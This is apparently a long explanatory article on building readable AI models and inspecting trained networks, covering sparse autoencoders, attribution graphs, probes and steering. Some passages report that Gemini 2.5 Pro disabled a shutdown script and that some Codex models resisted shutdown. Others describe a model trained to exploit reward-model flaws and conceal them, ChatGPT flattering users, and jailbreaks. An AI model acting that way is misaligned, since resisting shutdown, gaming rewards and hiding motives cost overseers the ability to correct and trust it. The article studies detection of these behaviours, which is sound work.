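A large set of good models isn't enough, because it could consist of a million minor variants of one deep network, none of them readable. The good models must also differ in their predictions, so that some of them are probably close to a simple function. In her original article, Rudin offered this as a theory that might or might not hold. In AIhub's August 2026 interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she said that she and her collaborators now have several proofs that simple models match complex ones under very general conditions when the data are noisy.

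Having many equally good models also makes individual decisions more arbitrary. The list above clears a 24-year-old with two prior offenses, but the longer list from the other three runs flags him, and their accuracy gives little reason to prefer either. Someone flagged by only one of the lists may object to this variety, but Rudin regards it as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them or add a requirement such as fairness.

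### Where readability is cheap and where it isn't

Rudin told AIhub that black boxes are fine for advertising, for labeling pictures of dogs, and for work that a person checks afterward, such as outlining organs in medical scans. She considers the data for loans, criminal risk and many medical problems too noisy to support a complicated model.

The evidence for that view is good for data in tables with meaningful columns, although much of it comes from Rudin's own group. Sometimes readability improves accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms she tried on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came after engineers read the simple models, spotted errors in the data and helped correct them.

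Rudin therefore suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Companies that charge for each prediction have little reason to report this voluntarily, since customers could apply a three-rule list themselves.

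Readable models are harder to build for images because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head and throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species, and it is about as accurate as the ordinary network her colleagues derived it from. A viewer can see which parts the network compared, but not why it counts two of them as alike, because a deep network still computes the similarities.

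Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, put named concepts between the input and the answer. A network first estimates concepts that people have labeled in the training data, such as "striped wing", and a simple formula then predicts the bird's species from those estimates alone. If the network has misjudged the wing, a user can correct that estimate and rerun the formula. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this design often reduces accuracy, because the bottleneck may discard useful information that the listed concepts don't cover. The concept names can also be misleading because of concept leakage, in which a value labeled "sports", for example, might also carry information about gender that the formula then uses.

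The Rashomon effect also appears in concept bottleneck models. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues used a single training process to produce several models that were equally accurate but relied on different internal logic, so a user can choose among them.

Models that are readable by construction are hardest to build for language. Rudin told AIhub that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody has settled what "interpretable" would mean for them.

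### Language models built to be read

Two recent projects have tried to build models that are readable by construction. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero at every training step, so that each neuron had very few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

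The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit, or connected set of parts, that could still perform the task when they froze everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense transformers that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit's parts severely damaged performance on the task, which is good evidence that the model relied on them.

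One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes a "quote detector", which is positive at any opening quotation mark, and a "quote type", which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. At the last token, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

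Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two opening brackets among ten tokens would give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error.

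This is as close as anyone has come to reading a language model's calculation in full, but the models are tiny, and the researchers worked through only three circuits by hand, at about a day each. They chose those circuits because they looked simple. In circuits for harder tasks, some nodes still mix several concepts. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers do not expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of a sparse model's nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike the weights of dense models.

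Guide Labs took an approach that needs fewer resources and is closer to a concept bottleneck. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the company's Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts. They had another language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into named concepts, and trained a classifier to label the rest of the training text. In a blind comparison, people rated how well these names fit each concept's characteristic words at 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written for the same words.

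A concept module sits between Steerling's last transformer layer and the matrix that scores the possible tokens. It splits the final vector $h$ into three parts, and the score $\ell_y$ for each token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \ell_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k} + W_y \cdot \hat{u} + W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

The vector $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for many more unnamed ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. $W_y$ is the row of the matrix for token $y$. A user can therefore see exactly how much each named concept added to a token's score.

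That exactness follows from defining $\varepsilon$ as the remainder, so the sum would come out right even if the named concepts contributed nothing. Madsen and colleagues recognize this danger and randomly switch off the remainder during training so that the model learns not to depend on it. They report that larger models send more of each prediction through concepts and less through the remainder. The share that goes through the named concepts is what matters to a reader.

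Steerling's training also helps with the problem SHAP has with missing inputs. The model learns by filling in masked words, so when a researcher masks a word to see how much it mattered, the model has already been trained on that kind of input.

The loss in performance is modest. The concept module accounts for 4 percent of the parameters, and Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of that of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, the loss from adding concepts did not grow with scale. But Steerling loses less performance than a weight-sparse model partly because much less of it is readable. The module shows which concepts affected the choice of a word, but the layers that activated those concepts remain as opaque as in any other transformer. Madsen and colleagues call the model inherently interpretable with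 respect to particular questions and do not claim that a person can understand all of it.

### Repairing a readable model

Suppose a court objects that the first rule of the CORELS list treats young men differently from young women. Angelino and colleagues in effect tested a fix for this when they reran CORELS using only age and prior offenses. The new list flags anyone with more than three prior offenses and anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy is again comparable to that of COMPAS. Readers can compare the two lists to see whom the change affects. For example, the new list no longer flags a 19-year-old man with no record, but it does flag a 19-year-old woman with two prior offenses, whom the old list did not.

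Deleting the first rule by hand would have been riskier than relearning the list. CORELS keeps a rule only if it lowers the error on the training data by at least half a percentage point, so deleting any one rule would add more than 30 errors among about 6,200 people. Relearning the list lets the other rules adjust and recover some of the lost accuracy.

Other faults don't correspond to any single rule. No rule mentions race, so an engineer couldn't equalize false alarms between Black and white people by deleting one. The engineer would have to change how the list uses age and criminal record, which supply nearly all of its predictive power, and accuracy would probably fall. But the engineer could at least see how much accuracy the change lost and whom it made worse off.

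Repairs to the language models are less predictable. Steerling's users can turn a named concept up or down while the model runs, without retraining, and the formula gives the immediate effect on every token's score. But if "sports" also carries information about gender, turning it down changes both, and information about sports may still reach the output through the unnamed concepts or the remainder. Gao and colleagues could see the fault in the weight-sparse model's bracket circuit and used it to predict errors, but they did not try to correct it. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so altering them to handle long lists could disturb other tasks.

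## The case for reverse-engineering trained networks

Companies already rely on dense transformers, and a weight-sparse model of the same ability would need at least 100 times as much computation. To understand the models now in use, researchers therefore have to study them as they are, which is what those in mechanistic interpretability do.

Researchers who reverse-engineer trained networks have better access to their subject than most scientists do. A biologist has to infer what happens in a living cell from imperfect measurements. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, points out that someone with a copy of a network has all its weights, can record every activation, and can run as many controlled experiments as the computing budget allows. The output depends only on the weights, the input and the random draw among likely tokens.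 The full cause of any decision is therefore somewhere in those numbers, although they are far from a description that a person could use.

Tests of behavior only sample what a model can do. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different texts of 20 tokens, so tests can easily miss a fault that depends on an unusual phrase. They can also miss common faults. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage impulsive actions. Expert testers had felt that something was off, but the company learned what was wrong from users' reports. Goodfire argues that better tools might have let OpenAI trace the testers' unease to a specific change inside the model. That is plausible, though nobody has shown that such tools would have caught this fault.

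The argument is strongest for faults that good test results would hide. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares questioning a model about deception to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may tell you something, but it would be unwise to rely on them. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan, likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems found, and scan it again.

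He also advises companies not to train models directly on the results of the scan. The scan is useful because it is independent of training, and rewarding a model for good scan results removes that independence. Even repeatedly adjusting training in response to the results would gradually weaken the check.

According to Amodei, Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was more cautious himself, expecting a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. He worried that extremely capable systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before such a method was ready.

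### Activation patching

Recording activations shows what happened during a run, but not which activations affected the output. Activation patching tests this by copying an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the same sentence about Oakland with "Sacramento". A researcher runs the Oakland sentence again, replaces one vector in the residual stream with the vector recorded at the same place in the Dallas run, and lets the model finish.

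A convenient measure is the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento". The effect of the patch is the share of the gap between the two runs that it closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{Oakland}}}{s_{\text{Dallas}} - s_{\text{Oakland}}}$$

If the difference is 6 in the Dallas run, −4 in the Oakland run and 3 after the patch (invented figures), the patch has closed 70 percent of the gap. The result depends heavily on where the researcher patches. Patching an early layer at the city's name may switch the answer completely, while patching a late layer there may do nothing, because attention has already moved the information to the end of the sentence.

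Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, calls patching the "gold standard" for establishing causes but notes that it requires a lot of computation. For a ten-token sentence, a model with 126 layers has 1,260 places to patch and nearly 800,000 pairs of places. Attribution patching reduces the work by using gradients to estimate the effects of patching each place, all at once, though the estimates are less precise.

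Patching can show that a vector carries whatever distinguishes Dallas from Oakland, but not whether the vector represents "Dallas", "Texas" or both. To see whether the model uses "Texas" as an intermediate step in reaching "Austin", researchers have to divide the vector into meaningful parts.

### Superposition

Neurons are the obvious parts of a network to study, but many of them respond to unrelated things. In one small language model, a single neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Anthropic's interpretability team explored the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to understand completely.

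Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how it could work. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so the network places three arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. When only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the stored vector is $d_1$ and the readings are

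$$d_1 \cdot d_1 = 1, \qquad d_2 \cdot d_1 = -\tfrac12, \qquad d_3 \cdot d_1 = -\tfrac12$$

The two readings of minus one half are interference, which occurs because the features share the space. Setting negative numbers to zero and leaving positive ones unchanged removes both readings and recovers the first feature exactly. Many networks use this operation, called ReLU, as their nonlinear function.

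The scheme becomes less accurate when several features are active together. If the first two both have a strength of 1, each reads as one half, and if all three do, the arrows cancel and each reads as zero. Sharing therefore works best when features are rarely active at the same time. That is a reasonable assumption for language, because few sentences involve Dallas, late payments and Korean grammar all at once.

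The arrangement would also explain why single neurons are confusing. If each neuron represented one coordinate of the plane, the first neuron's value would be 1 for the first feature and −½ for either of the others. The features would be arranged in an orderly way, but looking at one neuron at a time would not reveal them.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, researchers need to recover the directions without knowing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the model, rewrites it as a list of feature strengths $f$, and uses that list to rebuild the vector:

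$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how strongly each feature is present, and the cutoff, adjusted by $b$, silences weak readings. Each column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{x}$ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength. The list $f$ is much longer than $x$, but most of its entries should be zero. Training minimizes

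$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error, which keeps the description close to the original activations. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features and so favors descriptions that use few features. The designer fixes each decoder column at length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns.

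The three arrows show why the penalty is necessary. A dictionary with four features pointing right, left, up and down could also rebuild every vector in the plane. But to rebuild $d_2$, it would need 0.5 of "left" and about 0.87 of "up", a total of 1.37, whereas a dictionary containing $d_2$ itself needs only 1. Both dictionaries have the same reconstruction error, but the penalty is lower for the one containing the arrows the network used.

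The penalty also makes the estimated feature strengths too low. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the strength that minimizes the combined error and penalty for a feature whose true strength is 1 is 0.9, because lowering the strength to 0.9 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Every setting involves a trade-off, since a larger $\lambda$ makes descriptions shorter but less accurate.

After training, researchers name each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly, or have another language model do so. In 2023, Anthropic's team split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In 2025, Amodei reported more than 30 million from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent. When the team artificially strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model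 brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so the team had probably found only a small fraction of them.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network. It might find "Dallas" in an early layer and "Texas" in a later one without showing whether one led to the other. Transcoders are designed to describe the step between the two. A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and penalty as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input instead of rebuilding the input.

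Transcoders make connections between features easy to calculate. An earlier feature's contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by how well its decoder direction matches the later feature's encoder direction. The weights fix that match, so only the strength changes with the input. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, where they did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and ease of interpretation.

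At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the design across layers. Each feature in their cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

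Here $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ is the list of feature strengths, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the prediction of the feed-forward output. JumpReLU sets readings below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The loss again adds a penalty to the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

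The tanh function rises steeply and then levels off, so a very strong feature is penalized only slightly more than a fairly strong one. The penalty therefore comes closer to counting active features and does less to shrink their strengths. It also includes the length of the decoder vector, so training can't reduce the penalty just by making feature strengths tiny and decoder vectors long.

Transcoders give shorter explanations when their features can write to several layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder replaced that chain with features in the first layer. In a comparison using ten million features of each type, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones.

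Replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives an imperfect copy of the model, called a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy by holding the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original model's run and adding "error nodes" that supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The corrected copy then matches the original's output exactly, but this is true by construction, as with the remainder in Steerling.

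With attention fixed, one feature's influence on another is linear, so the researchers can draw these influences as an attribution graph. The nodes are input tokens, active features, error nodes and possible outputs. An arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the strength of $s$ multiplied by the weight between them. The values of the arrows into a feature add up to its reading before the threshold. If "Texas" contributes 1.5 to "say Austin", "say a capital" contributes 1.0 and an error node subtracts 0.3, the reading for "say Austin" is 2.2, and the feature becomes active if its threshold is below 2.2.

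The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. The researchers usually remove about 90 percent of the nodes, and the smaller graph accounts for about 20 percent less of the behavior. They then group related features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a transcoder of 30 million features to apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model first identified Texas or had memorized an association between Dallas and Austin.

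The graph contained both routes. On the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that promotes naming a capital. The two branches met at features that promote the word "Austin". The shorter route connected Dallas directly to Austin, as one would expect from a memorized association.

Because the graph describes the corrected copy, Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. After choosing the labels and groups, they set each group's activations to a negative multiple of their normal value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. With "say a capital" suppressed, the model completed the sentence with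 something other than a capital.

In a test similar to activation patching, they also took the features for California from the matching question about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". Dallas was still in the prompt, so this is strong evidence that the model uses a representation of the state to choose the capital. Swapping in places that aren't US states also worked in some cases, but their features had to be activated more strongly.

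Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answers. Ameisen and colleagues usually try the intervention at several layers and use the layer with the largest effect. So the experiments are better evidence for the Texas step than for the exact strength of any arrow.

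The same approach produced evidence of something the model had learned to conceal. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and had penalized it for mentioning those flaws. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature associated with the flaws that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried. When they removed the dialogue format, the feature was active in only one of the 100 texts.

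One supposed flaw was a preference for poems followed by a rhyme about the poem itself. Suppressing the flaw-related features reduced the probability of such a rhyme from about 48 percent to 12 percent. When another prompt asked about law schools, the model often ended its answers with irrelevant advice. Of 50 sampled continuations, 42 percent told the user to call 911 about crimes and 56 percent encouraged voting. The intervention reduced these figures to 6 percent and zero.

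This is close to what Amodei hopes a scan will do, since asking the model would not have revealed its motive. But the researchers knew about the hidden goal before they looked for it. They also found that when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence came through pathways that bypassed the flaw-related features. An engineer who removed only those features might leave part of the habit intact.

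### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This is a serious limit for auditors, who can use the method to learn how a model did something but not to show that it never does something else.

Part of the difficulty is that the features can't reproduce all of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues call the remainder "dark matter". The transcoder for Haiku used an average of 235 active features per token and still had a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. Error nodes, which represent this remainder, have no incoming arrows, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In a prompt that asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.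 The model refused the request, but the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. A transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on unusual inputs, which are the ones an inspector most needs explained.

The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a story that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt". The graph attributes the next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, when the model picked 1945 from a list of years for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the correct option but did not show how the model identified it as correct.

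Anthropic published an extension in July 2025 that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to the graphs. Complexity is the obstacle, because each attention score involves two tokens and explaining it requires considering pairs of features, one from each token. With 235 features active at each token, a single score could involve about 55,000 pairs.

### What has changed since 2025

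Researchers outside Anthropic can now draw these graphs. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe a public software library, Circuit Tracer, that supports small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They also describe a separate library from the research group EleutherAI.

Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent how a model computes its outputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) used a toy model with a known mechanism and found that the transcoder could rewrite a multi-step calculation as a sum of single steps. The outputs still matched, and common sparsity penalties favored this rewriting. In the Dallas graph, this casts more doubt on the direct route to Austin than on the Texas step, because the California swap tested the Texas step in the original model.

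Researchers have also tried to make features more useful for inspecting long conversations. A sparse autoencoder normally describes one token at a time, which can produce millions of feature activations for a single transcript, many of them about syntax. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, averaged the residual stream over each turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. In one test, a model claimed that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9. The strongest token-level features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-level feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

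The averages lose detail, however. A language model judge picked the right turn out of ten 74 percent of the time using turn-level features and 95 percent of the time using token-level ones. But when asked which set described the turn more completely, the judge chose the turn-level features 77 percent of the time. An inspector looking for a broad tendency would probably start with the averages, then examine single tokens to find where it arose.

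A feature may describe a behavior well but be of little use for changing it. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether adjusting it will alter the model's behavior. Engineers can use these connections to choose among features that all seem relevant.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced a newer technique, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It lists the words a model is disposed to use at a given point, whether or not the model goes on to write them, and it doesn't need a dictionary of features. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, with one row for each output of a function. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one linear map for each layer, which a researcher applies to the activations.

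The patterns the lens finds make up what the researchers call the J-space, a small part of the model's activity. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can report what is in the J-space and change its contents when asked, but is less able to report on the rest of its processing. Because the lens reads out concepts linked to single words, it is more useful for intermediate ideas that have a name, such as "Texas" in the Dallas question, than for computation that has no convenient word.

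The original J-lens weighted all positions equally, including some that contributed mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the activations at each layer into clusters, computed a Jacobian for each cluster, and learned how much to weight each one. In practice, the weighting mostly removes clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, the resulting J++ lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did.

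Some researchers have gone back to reading neurons directly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) both recommend this approach.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team's main aim had historically been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into parts. Over the previous year, it had moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of particular incidents.

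Lindsey's reasons strengthen the argument for looking inside networks. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As models write down less of their reasoning, inspectors who read only the text will miss more. The new priorities are also compatible with Amodei's target for 2027, since detecting most problems may not require a complete description of the network, which will take longer to produce.

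## The case for partial understanding judged by results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda runs, announced a similar change a year before Anthropic's. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, the team explains why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Progress had been disappointing, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and take many actions in a row. Where interpretability had helped, the researchers usually had a very incomplete understanding of the model. The team therefore decided to judge its work by whether it helps with a measurable task.

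The process starts with a distant goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Researchers can't experiment on future models, so they choose a "proxy task" on a current one. The task should have a measurable result, and success should give them reason to think they are closer to the goal. They try simple methods first, such as rewording the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more complex ones only if those fail.

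Sometimes the simplest methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning, are enough to find a fix. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through math problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow, although its behavior looked like self-preservation. When the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority, the model always complied. The team didn't need to examine the model's activations. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this clarification. This approach also requires a model to write down its reasons, which recent models do less.

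### Linear probes

The simplest tool that does use activations is the linear probe, which is the lender's formula with activations in place of years of credit history. A researcher collects texts that do and don't involve some concept, records the model's activation vector $h$ for each, and fits a weight for every coordinate. A cruder version skips the fitting and uses the difference between two averages as the weights $w$:

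$$w = \text{mean of } h \text{ with the concept} - \text{mean of } h \text{ without it}$$

If the average vector is (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the difference is (2, 0), so only the first coordinate affects the score.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team reported a comparison between linear probes and probes built from sparse autoencoder features, using both to detect whether a user of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, wanted something harmful. They expected the feature-based probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can use every coordinate, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, while a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this.

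The training set for the probes contained 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safeguards. Other prompts only looked harmful, for instance because they quoted a dangerous request and asked how many words it contained. The test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

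The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on its training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could separate harmful from harmless prompts even in the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

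Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on its reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. The model may also not represent "harmful intent" as a combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no small set of features for it. Smith and colleagues could not tell which explanation mattered more, and they were no longer sure that a perfect autoencoder would beat a linear probe. For detecting harmful intent, the linear probe is still the better choice.

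Other comparisons mostly agree. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that autoencoder probes did not consistently beat simpler methods, even under difficult conditions. However, researchers at Anthropic found that autoencoders were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology.

The autoencoder did help Smith and colleagues build a fair test. One of its best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. It worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. The linear probe outperformed the autoencoder, but some of its success came from data that the autoencoder had helped to clean.

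In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simple methods when a researcher already knows which concept to look for. Google DeepMind describes one such discovery, in which researchers using autoencoders to study false answers found features that track whether a model has information about a particular person or thing. Adjusting those features could make the model invent an answer or deny having information that it had.

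Nanda told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". But the bank's engineer can't determine from a probe alone whether the credit score depends on what the probe detects.

### Steering and AxBench

Steering tests for that dependence by changing the activations. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the vector at some layer:

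$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Here $w$ has length one and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the small example, $w$ is (1, 0), so a strength of 2 moves the harmless average (1, 1) to the harmful average (3, 1). A strength of 20 would move it to (21, 1), far outside the range that later layers normally receive, so the model's writing would probably get worse.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with the ordinary ways of controlling a model. They took 500 concepts for each layer they studied from the published labels of autoencoder features, and asked each method to make a Gemma 2 model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model rated the answers 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

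$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A fluent, relevant answer with only a weak trace of the concept gets 2 for fluency, 2 for relevance and 1 for the concept, for an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is also 0.

They also tested how well most of the methods could detect the same concepts in text. These are average results:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
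| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked best. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering, and was the only steering method that came near fine-tuning. A classifier that just counted words scored 0.914 on detection, which makes the other detection scores less impressive.

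The linear probe was almost the best detector but one of the worst ways to steer. A good detector has to ignore irrelevant variation, and this can make its direction worse for steering. Suppose a concept moves activations along (1, 0) and an unrelated property moves them along (1, 1). The probe can cancel the unrelated property by using the direction (1, −1). This direction detects the concept perfectly, but adding it to the activations also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect. Something similar may have happened with the autoencoders, where choosing features with labeled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

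Wu and colleagues thought poor labels explained at least part of the autoencoders' weak results. A language model had written the labels, and such labels tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. If a feature's label is wrong, steering with that feature will look like a failure even when it has a consistent effect.

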